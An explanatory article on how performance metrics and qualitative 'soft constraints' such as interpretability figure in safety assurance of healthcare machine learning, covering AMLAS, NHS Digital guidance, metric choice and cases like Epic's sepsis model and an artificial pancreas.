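# Performance metrics and soft constraints in assuring healthcare machine learning

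## What metrics and soft constraints are, and where the distinction comes from

A machine learning model for healthcare learns from past cases to produce an output about a new patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a suggested treatment. Before a hospital relies on the model, someone has to judge whether it is good enough and safe enough. The usual evidence is performance metrics, which are numbers that developers compute by running the model on test cases whose true answers they already know. Clinicians also want to understand an output, know when to overrule it, and avoid abrupt changes in treatment. English health guidance calls these properties soft constraints. They have no agreed numerical measure, and people judge them largely by qualitative criteria.

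### The basic metrics

Breast screening will be a recurring example. In a double-reading service, two readers examine every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and the service recalls women for further tests if their images look suspicious. Suppose a model replaces the second reader. It reads the images of 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, and recommends whether to recall each one. The model and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

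| Illustrative counts | Cancer present | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends recall | 90 true positives | 495 false positives |
| Model recommends no recall | 10 false negatives | 9,405 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who have cancer, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. It is much lower than the other two because cancer is rare among women who come for screening, so even a 5% error rate among those without cancer produces 495 false alarms, more than the 100 cancers there are to find. In a clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 women have cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 67%.

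All three metrics presuppose a yes-or-no answer. Most models of this kind first produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold above which the score counts as a recommendation to recall. A lower threshold catches more cancers and recalls more healthy women. If one plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold, the result is a curve known as the receiver operating characteristic, and the area under the curve, or AUC, is the area beneath it. It also has a plain reading as a probability:

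AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

where S₁ is the score of a randomly drawn woman with cancer and S₀ the score of a randomly drawn woman without. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a model that ranks every cancer above every healthy case gets 1. The threshold that the hospital will actually use appears nowhere in the formula.

A model is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities. Among women with a score of 0.2, for example, about 20% should have cancer. Formally, P(cancer | S = s) = s for every s. A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. If all the scores of a perfectly calibrated model are halved, the women stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change, but 40% of the women who now score 0.2 have cancer.

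### From hazards to requirements

A metric measures the model's answers, but harm also depends on what people do with them. If the model misses a cancer, the human reader may spot it and the woman may come to no harm, but if the reader has got used to agreeing with the model, she may go home untreated. Safety engineers therefore start from the hazard, a situation that can lead to patient harm if nobody controls it. One hazard here is that the service fails to recall a woman whose cancer was visible on the image. An ML safety requirement is one placed on the model because breaching it would contribute to such a hazard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

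The method behind the English guidance comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the building of a safety case for a machine learning component into six stages:

1. Safety assurance scoping, which settles which of the whole system's safety requirements fall on the component.
2. Safety requirements, which turns those into requirements on the model.
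3. Data management.
4. Model learning.
5. Model verification.
6. Model deployment.

Developers work through the stages alongside ordinary development and go back to an earlier stage when something fails. A bad verification result may mean that they need more data or that the requirement was wrong.

Most of what matters for soft constraints happens between stages 1 and 2. A stage 1 requirement mentions no metric or technology. For the invented second reader, it might be that the service shall not miss cancers that two human readers would have found. Stage 2 turns this into terms developers can build and test against, perhaps a sensitivity of at least 88% at a specificity of at least 94% on images from each listed type of X-ray machine (illustrative figures again). Hawkins and colleagues use X-ray cancer screening as one of their examples. They expect such requirements to specify true and false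 positive rates, and to take account of how well human experts do the same task and how closely a clinician checks the output.

Stage 2 must include both performance requirements, which concern quantitative metrics, and robustness requirements, which concern how well the model copes with inputs that resemble its training data but don't match it (both are defined in Note 8). Notes 9 and 10 caution against treating the required metrics as safety itself. According to Note 9, developers generally cannot measure risk directly from a model, so they have to translate safety into measurable stand-ins. Errors that count the same in a metric can also differ greatly in consequence. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. According to Note 10, a single performance measure is rarely enough, and relying heavily on one tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance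 criteria but behave in unintended ways.

Hawkins and colleagues discuss soft constraints in Note 7. They grant that properties such as interpretability may be crucial to whether people accept a component, especially where it works as part of a team of people and machines, but they admit such a property as an ML safety requirement only if developers can link it clearly to a safety outcome. For example, a radiologist might want the second reader to mark the region behind each recommendation to recall, because otherwise she cannot tell a suspected lesion from a skin fold and may dismiss a true finding as a false alarm, missing a cancer. The link to safety is clear in that case. She might also want the results in the same typeface as the rest of the hospital's software, but someone would have to show how a different typeface could harm patients before that became a safety requirement.

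The document uses "shall" for compulsory requirements and notes only for clarification. It uses "shall" for performance and robustness but discusses soft constraints in a note. In the later journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) keep performance and robustness "as a minimum" and repeat that one threshold is rarely enough, using the balance of false negatives and false positives in patient scans as an example. Their account of stage 2 no longer mentions soft constraints. They also say that they are concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models.

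### How the distinction reached the health service

AMLAS was written for any industry, and a research project examined whether hospitals needed their own version. According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance FRamework for Machine Learning in the Healthcare Domain (SAFR)* page, the project's partners concluded that AMLAS closely matched actual practice and that supplementary guidance would be enough.

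That answer is based on a small amount of fieldwork. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, held three one-hour online workshops with each of two manufacturers and took them through AMLAS stage by stage, using a prepared list of questions. Manufacturer A made a model that acts as second reader of mammograms, a real version of the example used here. Manufacturer B made a model that identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care, and the firm's own staff then coach those patients.

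Both firms inferred safety from metrics. Manufacturer A tracked recall rate, cancer detection rate, sensitivity and specificity at each site. Manufacturer B wanted an AUC above 0.80 and no false negatives for extreme events such as death. Neither firm derived these figures step by step from the hazards of the wider system, as AMLAS sets out. Both implicitly reasoned that fewer false negatives meant a safer product, because a false negative could harm a patient. Manufacturer A's representatives said that in their case it was "difficult to separate improved performance with improved safety", but added that safety as a whole depended on more than metrics and that they covered the rest through deployment methods and workflow design.

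It would be unfair to call this negligence, because accuracy is a large part of safety for a model that outputs only recall or no recall. Laher and colleagues worried that a metric not specific enough to its context, such as one that combines types of patient who need separate figures, could pass the manufacturer's test and still compromise the safety of the surrounding system. When the workshops discussed other kinds of safety requirement, interpretability was the only addition suggested, and Manufacturer B's staff wondered whether to separate it from explainability. This discussion led to one of the review's five themes, which was how performance metrics and soft constraints each contribute to safety. Laher and colleagues suggested that soft constraints such as transparency should potentially become explicit criteria in safety assessments, and that manufacturers would have to consider what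 performance they were willing to give up for them.

Six hours of workshops with two firms are enough to show that the practice of inferring safety from metrics exists, but not how common it is. Laher and colleagues acknowledge that including only two manufacturers ties the review to particular technologies and working practices, and that a larger number might have produced other themes. They chose the firms, and because the sample was so small, they grouped the answers by theme without formal coding, the usual procedure for labelling interview material systematically. The authors included staff of two companies, Kheiron Medical Technologies and Health Navigator, and Ibrahim Habli of York, who is also an author of AMLAS. These limitations don't make the account of the two firms' practices doubtful, but the favourable verdict on AMLAS deserves a little more caution.

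NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited on 2 February 2023, followed the review within months. Its five themes correspond closely to the review's five, and one is headed "Performance metrics vs soft constraints". Under that heading, NHS Digital warns that high performance is not the same as safe performance, asks manufacturers to justify each metric they select, and recommends that they identify soft constraints early and treat them as safety requirements. It lists the first two points as general considerations. The third is the only one with a specific action, which is to extend the part of the AMLAS argument that deals with types of requirement. Elsewhere, the guidance includes a table of the points at which clinicians should take part.

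Hawkins and colleagues gave interpretability as an example of a soft constraint, and Laher and colleagues gave transparency. NHS Digital later used trust as its example, while recommending that manufacturers consider interpretability and explainability case by case. Trust is harder to require of a model because it is people's attitude towards the model, and more trust is not always safer. NHS Digital acknowledges that definitions of soft constraints are ambiguous and depend on who is defining the term and for which user.

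### Whether the guidance still applies

A mirror of the NHS Digital website carries the guidance without a withdrawal notice, but there is no sign that NHS England, which has since absorbed NHS Digital, has reaffirmed it. NHS England's *Digital clinical safety* page, last edited on 29 May 2026, refers readers to a separate NHS site for guidance and does not mention AMLAS.

"In force" was probably never the right phrase for the 2023 guidance, because it is advice on how to apply a voluntary method. The obligations come from two clinical risk management standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a clinical safety case, which is why an AMLAS safety case can be useful to a manufacturer in England. The current versions date from 2018. NHS England says in the supporting information for its *National review of clinical risk management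 standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that the standards do not adequately address the risks of newer technologies, including machine learning. A public consultation was to run from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*. In question 28 of the consultation paper, NHS England asked whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology. A manufacturer can still use the 2023 guidance as a source of good questions, but citing it as a current NHS requirement would be a mistake.

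### A number is one thing, a trade another

In the central sentence of its guidance, NHS Digital describes performance metrics as "hard constraints due to their quantitative nature" and contrasts them with soft constraints, which are judged by criteria that "may be largely qualitative". This distinction has a flaw that matters in practice, because it conflates two independent questions: whether a requirement is expressed as a number, and whether anyone may accept a shortfall in it in exchange for a gain elsewhere.

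| Illustrative requirement on the second reader | Has a number? | May be traded? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity shall not fall below 88% at any site, whatever else improves | Yes | No |
| The model should flag about 5% of healthy women, or somewhat more if it finds more cancers | Yes | Yes |
| The model shall never recommend recall without marking a region that a radiologist can recognise as the reason | No | No |
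| The wording of a result should be natural to a radiologist, as far as accuracy allows | No | Yes |

The manufacturers in the review had both hard and soft numerical requirements. As worded, Manufacturer B's rule of no false negatives for extreme events allowed no trade-offs, although a developer could hardly guarantee it in use without flagging everyone. Staff at the same firm weighed its AUC target of 0.80 against how often partner organisations could practically supply fresh data. In its advice on choosing metrics, NHS Digital says manufacturers will have to make trade-offs between measures such as sensitivity and specificity, which suggests that targets for these measures are soft constraints.

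The requirement in the third row of the table can be expressed as a number, zero breaches, as can any rule without exceptions. But counting breaches requires a radiologist to look at each marked region and decide whether it is recognisable as a reason, so the count is only as good as those decisions. The zero shows how strict the rule is, but not how to judge whether a case complies.

The NHS wording is true if "hard" means only what it does in "hard data" and "hard evidence", since a threshold on a metric gives a pass or a fail that is difficult to argue with. But "soft" also suggests optional, and "hard" suggests fixed. A busy development team may therefore drop a property that clinicians regard as indispensable because it lowers specificity by two points, or give a target that somebody chose for convenience more authority than it deserves. It is safer to keep "hard constraint" for a requirement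 that may not be breached or traded away, and "soft constraint" for a property whose fulfilment people judge largely by qualitative criteria. The requirement to mark a recognisable region is both hard and soft under these definitions.

### Soft constraints in optimisation

Engineers who train models already use "soft constraint" for something else, and this is a likely source of confusion when they sit down with clinicians. Paterson and colleagues describe the usual form of training: developers define a loss function, which measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones, and adjust the model's parameters to make the loss small. Suppose they also want to discourage some behaviour, and can measure the amount of it as g(θ), where θ stands for the parameters and g is zero when the behaviour is absent. They can forbid it outright:

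minimise L(θ) subject to g(θ) = 0

or they can put a price on it:

minimise L(θ) + λ g(θ), with λ > 0

In optimisation, a soft constraint discourages unwanted behaviour by adding a penalty to the loss L. The added quantity, λg(θ), is less ambiguously called a penalty term, where g measures the unwanted behaviour and λ sets how heavily each unit of it is penalised. For the second reader, g might measure how much the score changes when someone slightly brightens the image. Suppose an adjustment to the model would lower L by 0.03 and raise g by 0.2 (illustrative values). At λ = 0.1 the penalty rises by only 0.02, so the adjustment lowers the total and training will favour it. At λ = 0.5 the penalty rises by 0.1, which outweighs the reduction in L, so training will not favour the adjustment.

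A penalty term is therefore numerical and designed to be traded against other terms in the loss, whereas a soft constraint in the NHS sense has no agreed number, and clinicians may refuse to trade it at all. An engineer who hears that explainability is a soft constraint may reasonably look for a g to add to the loss. That can help, provided somebody checks that g measures what the clinicians meant. A model can score perfectly on a computed index of explainability while radiologists still cannot follow its reasons, and adjusting λ will not correct that.

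## Choosing performance metrics and finding what they leave out

Suppose the invented second reader is tested again, on mammograms from 10,000 women. This time 200 of the women have cancer, and 10 of those 200 have a rare type that looks different from the others on an X-ray. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Illustrative counts | Cancers | Found by the model | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common types | 190 | 180 | 95% |
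| Rare type | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All cancers | 200 | 182 | 91% |

A manufacturer would probably present this model by its headline metric, the number by which people mainly know and accept it, which here would be the overall sensitivity of 91%. That number hardly depends on the rare type. It would be 90% if the model had missed all ten rare cancers and 95% if it had found them all. The 95% confidence interval for overall sensitivity runs from about 86% to 95%, so a hospital that looks only at the headline metric cannot tell a model that misses every rare cancer from one that finds them all.

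Reporting the rare type separately is the right remedy, but a sensitivity of 20% measured on ten women is very uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 56%. If the true sensitivity were at the lower limit, the model would find two or more of ten rare cancers only about one time in 40, and at the upper limit it would find two or fewer about as rarely. The model may therefore miss nearly all cancers of this type, or it may find more than half.

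Averaging the two sensitivities with equal weight gives 57%, which exposes the gap, but the average still depends on the same ten women. It could plausibly lie anywhere from about 49% to 75%, even if the figure for common cancers were known exactly. Narrowing that range requires data from more women with the rare cancer. If the model found 12 of 60 rare cancers, its sensitivity for that cancer would again be 20%, with an interval of about 11% to 32%. At one rare cancer per 1,000 women screened, getting 60 cases would mean screening 60,000 women. Collecting X-rays of known cases from other hospitals is cheaper and good enough in principle, because sensitivity is measured only on women with cancer, but an archive may hold mostly the obvious examples.

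General advice on sample size would not have exposed the problem. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) cites early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 events, meaning patients in the smaller outcome group. The invented test has 200, which is enough by that standard, but the recommendations were meant to make the AUC and calibration of the whole model reasonably precise. If clinicians have singled out one type of cancer as dangerous to miss, the relevant count is the number of cancers of that type.

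Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, makes the same point about safety engineering in general. The lower the failure rate a developer wants to demonstrate, the more exact the estimate has to be. A pass rate on test samples gives a good estimate of the real failure rate only if failures are spread evenly over the inputs, which they are not in machine learning. Hawkins and colleagues add that developers often treat requirements as implicit in the data. This works badly for rare events, so somebody has to write a separate requirement for the rare type. Burton also expects that many applications will have no convincing argument unless the developer narrows what the model is used for. For the second reader, that might mean keeping two human readers for women known to be at higher risk of the rare type.

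### Three faults behind good numbers

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2022) audited a deep learning model that detects fractures near the hip on X-rays. Its AUC was very high, including on images from another hospital. But the audit found that the model made more errors in patients whose bones were already abnormal, for example from Paget's disease, which deforms bone. The threshold chosen at the first hospital also gave a different balance of missed fractures and false alarms at the second.

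Better metrics can reveal both faults. Sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold would show the shift between hospitals, which the AUC cannot do because it does not depend on a particular threshold. Error rates by bone disease would show the weakness in abnormal bones, but only if someone with clinical knowledge of conditions such as Paget's disease had thought to label the cases that way.

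Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage from the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation, a test on patients from outside the developer's data. It was one of several that found the model poor at ranking patients by risk and poorly calibrated. One likely reason was that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so part of the score reflected the doctor's existing suspicion.

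Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters, of which 7,401 (3.3%) involved sepsis, in four US health systems. The hospitals used the new version for alerts and ran the old one in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. At each site they set the threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

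| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC per encounter, range across sites | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site. But the score at which it reached 60% sensitivity was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different alarm system. All four sites had tuned the model to their own past patients, and Wong and colleagues could not say how it performs without that tuning.

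Even the improved figures depend on whether one counts patients or scores. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and an AUC per encounter leaves most of them out. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations both ways. When each patient counted once, with the highest score before sepsis began, the AUC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value 14.5%. When every score counted, they fell to 0.62 and 4%. The AUC fell less at the four sites that Wong and colleagues studied, but staff there would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Nurses receive the individual alerts, so the analysis that counts every score is the relevant one for them.

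A metric also leaves out any patients excluded from the evaluation. The developer advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not yet available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The 60% sensitivity applies to the remaining 70%, so the model flagged only about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases.

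Independent researchers found the original fault by computing ordinary metrics on their own patients, so what had been missing was the test rather than a better metric. Such metrics still don't show whether the alerts save lives, which the 2026 study was not designed to find out, or how many false alerts staff will tolerate before they stop reading them. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the old version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

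The pneumonia case is much harder to handle with metrics. Caruana and colleagues (2015) described models that predict which patients with pneumonia are likely to die, so that a hospital can admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Asthma appeared protective in the training records because doctors, knowing that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, quickly gave them intensive care, which worked well enough that fewer of them died. One model, which people could read, had learned this pattern. The researchers set aside the most accurate model, a neural network, because they could not see whether it had learned the same pattern or others equally dangerous.

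A hypothetical example shows why testing would not have helped. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under intensive care, that 15% would die under ordinary care, and that 10% of other patients die. A model that predicts a 5% risk for the asthma patients matches the records. It correctly ranks them below the others, and a calibration plot for asthma patients alone would look perfect. Ten times as many records from the same hospitals would confirm the 5% more precisely. But if a doctor sends such a patient home because of the 5% prediction, the true risk is at least 15%.

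The records contain no asthma patients who went without the extra care, so the records alone can't show how dangerous it would be to withhold it. Finding out requires knowing how doctors treated the patients in the data, or running a trial. Van Calster and colleagues' guidance does not cover predictions of what would happen under a treatment decision other than the one made.

Waiting for results from use may not expose such faults either. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) have since shown that a model can discriminate or calibrate well after deployment and still harm patients, through what they call harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if doctors withhold an aggressive treatment from patients with a poor predicted outlook, more of those patients die, and the predictions look accurate. In the pneumonia case, a person caught the fault by reading a model and recognising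 something medically absurd. This is probably the best argument for treating interpretability as a safety requirement, because here it was directly linked to a hazard.

### Putting clinical judgement into a metric

Most metrics also do not account for how bad each kind of error is. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is the clearest example. Suppose the model in the illustrative test also raises 490 false alarms among the 9,800 women without cancer. Its accuracy is then 94.9%. A rule that never recalls anybody has an accuracy of 98%, because 98% of the women do not have cancer. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 clinical guide, warns readers about this problem in screening for rare conditions.

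Net benefit is a metric that includes the missing judgement. For n patients, with TP true positives and FP false positives, it is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

where p is the risk at which a clinician would act. Consider a woman whose risk of cancer is exactly p, and a radiologist who is undecided about recalling her. If she has cancer, recall brings a benefit b. If she doesn't, it brings a harm h, in anxiety, further X-rays and perhaps a biopsy. Being undecided means that the expected benefit equals the expected harm:

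p × b = (1 − p) × h, so h/b = p/(1 − p)

The fraction in the formula is therefore the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of finding one cancer. At p = 1% it is 1/99, so the radiologist would accept 99 unnecessary recalls to find one cancer. At p = 2% it is 1/49.

Suppose the manufacturer can run the model at either of two thresholds. Operating point A is the one already described. Operating point B has a lower threshold, so the model finds eight more cancers but produces twice as many false alarms.

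| Illustrative operating point | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at p = 1% | Net benefit at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 182 | 490 | 0.0177 | 0.0172 |
| B | 190 | 980 | 0.0180 | 0.0170 |
| Recall everyone | 200 | 9,800 | 0.0101 | 0 |
| Recall no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.0172 is equivalent to finding 172 cancers per 10,000 women with no false alarms. B is better for a radiologist who would act at a risk of 1%, and A is better for one who would act at 2%. Their net benefits are equal at a risk threshold of p = 1.6%, where B's 490 extra false alarms offset the eight extra cancers it finds, at about 61 false alarms per cancer.

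Few clinicians have a value of p in mind, and "at what probability would you act?" is an odd question to ask a radiologist. Asking how many healthy women she would be willing to recall to find one more cancer elicits the same quantity in more familiar terms.

Clinicians will weigh unnecessary treatment against missed disease differently, and they need not be wrong. Van Calster and colleagues accept that the weights may vary with the patient's characteristics and preferences, the health system and the individual clinician. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before an operation how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, which helps clinicians decide between advanced and conservative surgery. The usual threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, but discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary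 advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, while one who uses 40% accepts up to three for every two.

Even with a range that wide, the disagreement often makes no difference. A decision curve plots net benefit for every p in the range, so that the model can be compared with treating everyone and treating no one. In the validation data of 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either policy at every threshold between 5% and 40%, so the surgeons could agree that the model was worth using without agreeing on a threshold.

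The disagreement matters for operating points A and B. If some radiologists would act at 1% and others at 2%, the curves cross inside that range, and more test data would only locate the crossing more precisely. Someone with the authority to decide has to choose on behalf of the women screened. Averaging the radiologists' answers to 1.5% and reporting B as the better choice would be wrong because it hides a disagreement about values.

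The ADNEX figures also show that a model with a high AUC, here 0.91, can improve a decision only slightly. At the usual threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The gain was small because almost half the tumours were malignant and missed cancers were weighted heavily, so advanced surgery for everyone already had a high net benefit.

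Net benefit also has limitations. It counts every cancer found equally, so it gives the same result whether the eight extra cancers at B are all of the rare type or are slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone. In the first case, B closes the gap that worried the manufacturer. In the second, the gain may be close to nothing. Net benefit doesn't help with pneumonia and asthma either, because a patient who survived thanks to intensive care appears in the records as rightly labelled low risk.

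### What the current guidance recommends

For a long time, many researchers picked one metric without much comparison of the alternatives. The 2021 scoping review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Primary Health Care* covered 90 studies. Researchers reported no performance figures for their models in 31 of these studies and used a single measure in 46 of the remaining 59.

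The guidance by Van Calster and colleagues is now the most thorough attempt to put this right. Its journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. It deals with models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and assesses 32 measures in five groups:

- discrimination, or how well the model ranks patients;
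- calibration;
- overall closeness of the probabilities to what happened;
- classification at a threshold, which includes sensitivity and specificity;
- clinical utility, which includes net benefit.

Van Calster and colleagues judge each measure by two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that incorrect probabilities can't score better on average than the correct ones. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or account for the consequences of errors in a principled way. Seventeen measures meet both criteria. The F1 score, a popular combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value, meets neither. It ignores true negatives, so it includes an assumption about the consequences of errors that nobody has stated or defended.

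The ADNEX data show what can go wrong when a measure is not proper. The model underestimated risk in these women, and in total 23% more of them had malignant tumours than it predicted. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, all the strictly proper measures improved. But nearly all the summary measures of classification, such as accuracy and F1, got worse, so a developer who relied on F1 would have rejected the correction.

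They recommend four things for every report:

1. the AUC;
2. a smoothed calibration plot, which shows predicted against observed risk;
3. a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve;
4. a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition.

Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values may accompany these measures as description but should never replace them. Van Calster and colleagues also insist that good discrimination and calibration alone don't justify using a model in practice. They advise drawing calibration plots for subgroups too, which would help with abnormal bones or a rare cancer if there were enough cases.

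This creates a difficulty for the usual safety requirements, including the invented one that the second reader should reach at least 88% sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues discuss the statement "we need at least 90% sensitivity because we want to find at least 90%" of cancers, and conclude that it seems reasonable but isn't. A fixed sensitivity can imply very different values of p, and therefore very different views of how bad a false alarm is, depending on how common the cancer is and how specific the model is.

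The objection to a minimum sensitivity is strong when the minimum is used to choose a threshold, but weaker when it is used to limit a hazard. If a service has evidence that two human readers now find 88% of cancers, it can reasonably refuse any replacement that finds fewer, and then use net benefit to choose among those that remain.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives such a figure for an aviation alert that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area. The alert's tolerable failure rate is one per 1,000 flight hours. From that, Pai sets a limit of 2 in 10,000 flights for failures of the component that recognises no-entry signs, and then a limit on how often the model may miss a sign in a single image. To do the same, a breast screening service would first need agreement on how many missed cancers are tolerable, which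 is a much more uncomfortable number to write down than a sensitivity.

### Physiology as a set of numerical requirements

The metrics so far compare outputs with true answers. A developer can also check whether outputs make medical sense, for example in an artificial pancreas. This device measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes, predicts its future level and adjusts the insulin dose. If the prediction is too high, the pump may give too much insulin and drive glucose dangerously low.

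Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, built part of a safety case for such a device, drawing on AMLAS. Their model was a small neural network that takes an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data at five-minute intervals and predicts the next half hour of glucose. They did not stop at the requirement that predictions be accurate. They broke it down into eight requirements taken from the body's metabolism, among them these:

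- glucose shall not rise or fall faster than is physiologically possible;
- a meal shall raise it;
- insulin shall lower it, after a delay;
- exercise shall lower it.

They rewrote all of these as formulas over the model's inputs and outputs, except the one on exercise, for which they had no data. For example, if the person has eaten more than a given amount in the past hour, predicted glucose must exceed a given level at some point in the next half hour. They then used formal verification, in which a program either proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range or reports a violation. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs in the test set.

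The model did very well on its main metric, with a typical error (the root mean squared error) of 3.03 mg/dL against a limit of 12. But in the first round of verification, it violated every physiological property the researchers checked. Bagheri and colleagues conclude that high precision does not necessarily show that an algorithm is correct.

They are right, though the complete failure is less damning than it looks. Each input could take any value between its minimum and maximum in the data, so the verifier could combine values that no real patient would show together, such as a large meal, a large insulin dose and an extreme glucose reading. Some violations may therefore concern patients who cannot exist. The low average error also has a simpler explanation. Only 0.11% of the readings, roughly 250 out of 230,000, were dangerously low, so the model could be quite wrong about the most dangerous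 moments with almost no effect on its average error. The rare cancer likewise had little effect on overall sensitivity.

The researchers' next step matters more for soft constraints. They narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some of the properties held. For example, they could prove that after a meal of a given size, a person starting at exactly 180 mg/dL would have a predicted glucose above 200 half an hour later. When they let the starting value vary from 180 to 183, the proof failed. A larger network satisfied some properties that the smaller one violated, and violated some that the smaller one satisfied. One proof on the larger network took 16 days.

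For a safety case, developers should change the model to meet the requirement rather than adjust the requirement until the model passes, and Bagheri and colleagues acknowledge that physicians and other experts need to help choose the thresholds. The data came from a simulator and covered the 20 virtual patients left after they removed those with impossible negative glucose values. The work therefore shows that physiology can be written as requirements that a program checks, but it is not evidence that any artificial pancreas is safe.

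### Are soft constraints just metrics nobody has defined?

In the glucose example, clinicians said they wanted a model to "behave sensibly", and people treated this as a soft constraint until somebody wrote eight formulas for it. An engineer might conclude that most supposed soft constraints are metrics nobody has defined yet, and that calling them qualitative is an excuse for not doing that work.

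The best evidence for this view comes from *Machine Learning with Requirements* by Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023). They argue that when a model behaves in unintended ways, it is violating requirements that people could often have stated before collecting any data. They trained models to predict the risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten, using data on people aged 40 or over from UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 volunteers. A person's risk of developing a disease within six years cannot be lower than their risk within five, but they trained a separate classifier for each period, so nothing forced the predictions to follow this rule.

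With logistic regression and random forests, about 20% of people received at least one prediction that broke the rule that risk cannot fall as the period lengthens. With neural networks and XGBoost, more than 99% did. The AUC did not reveal this problem, since the random forests had the lowest AUC at five years and the fewest violations. Giunchiglia and colleagues grant that the practical harm in this example is probably limited. But a doctor who saw such a prediction would rightly stop trusting the model, and might describe the problem as a lack of trust or plausibility, even though developers can count the violations. They can also prevent them by using a model in which predicted risk cannot fall over time. Developers can likewise count abrupt changes of dose, which appeared in a high-scoring policy for treating sepsis.

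So the engineer is right about many cases, and anyone who calls a property soft should show that they have tried to define it. There are three replies, some stronger than others.

The weakest objection is that defining the metric still takes judgement. Clinicians must decide how fast glucose may rise, or how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer detected. But every sensitivity threshold also requires judgement, and once clinicians have made it, a program can do the checking.

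People often learn which requirements to define only after they have seen a model's fault. For example, "Asthma shall not lower the predicted risk" is a good numerical requirement and easy to test, but as far as is known, nobody wrote it down before reading the model that broke it. A list of defined metrics covers only the faults its writers thought of, and being able to read the model helps people find the others. A longer list cannot replace reading the model, because it would still be incomplete.

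The third reply concerns properties that don't belong to the model alone. Whether a radiologist understands why the second reader recommends recall, and whether she overrules it when it is wrong, depend on her, her training and how much time she has. Studies do count how often radiologists overrule the model when it is wrong, but that number measures the radiologist and the model working together in one setting. It is not a performance metric, because it may change with the next radiologist while the model stays the same.

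The engineer should express requirements about the model's outputs as numbers wherever clinicians can agree on the rule. Evidence for requirements about what people understand and do has to come from people, though some of it may be numerical too.

### What better metrics repair

The faults are listed by how much a better metric helps, from most to least.

| What the headline metric missed | What a better metric can do | What is still needed |
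|---|---|---|
| A threshold that works at one hospital and not at another | Reveal it, through sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold | Local test data |
| Probabilities that are too high or too low | Reveal it, through a calibration plot | Enough cases in each subgroup that matters |
| Repeated false alerts, or patients left out of the count | Reveal it, by counting every alert and every patient | A decision on how many alerts staff can handle |
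| The relative harm of false alarms and missed cases | Include it, through net benefit | Clinicians' values of p, and someone to decide when they conflict |
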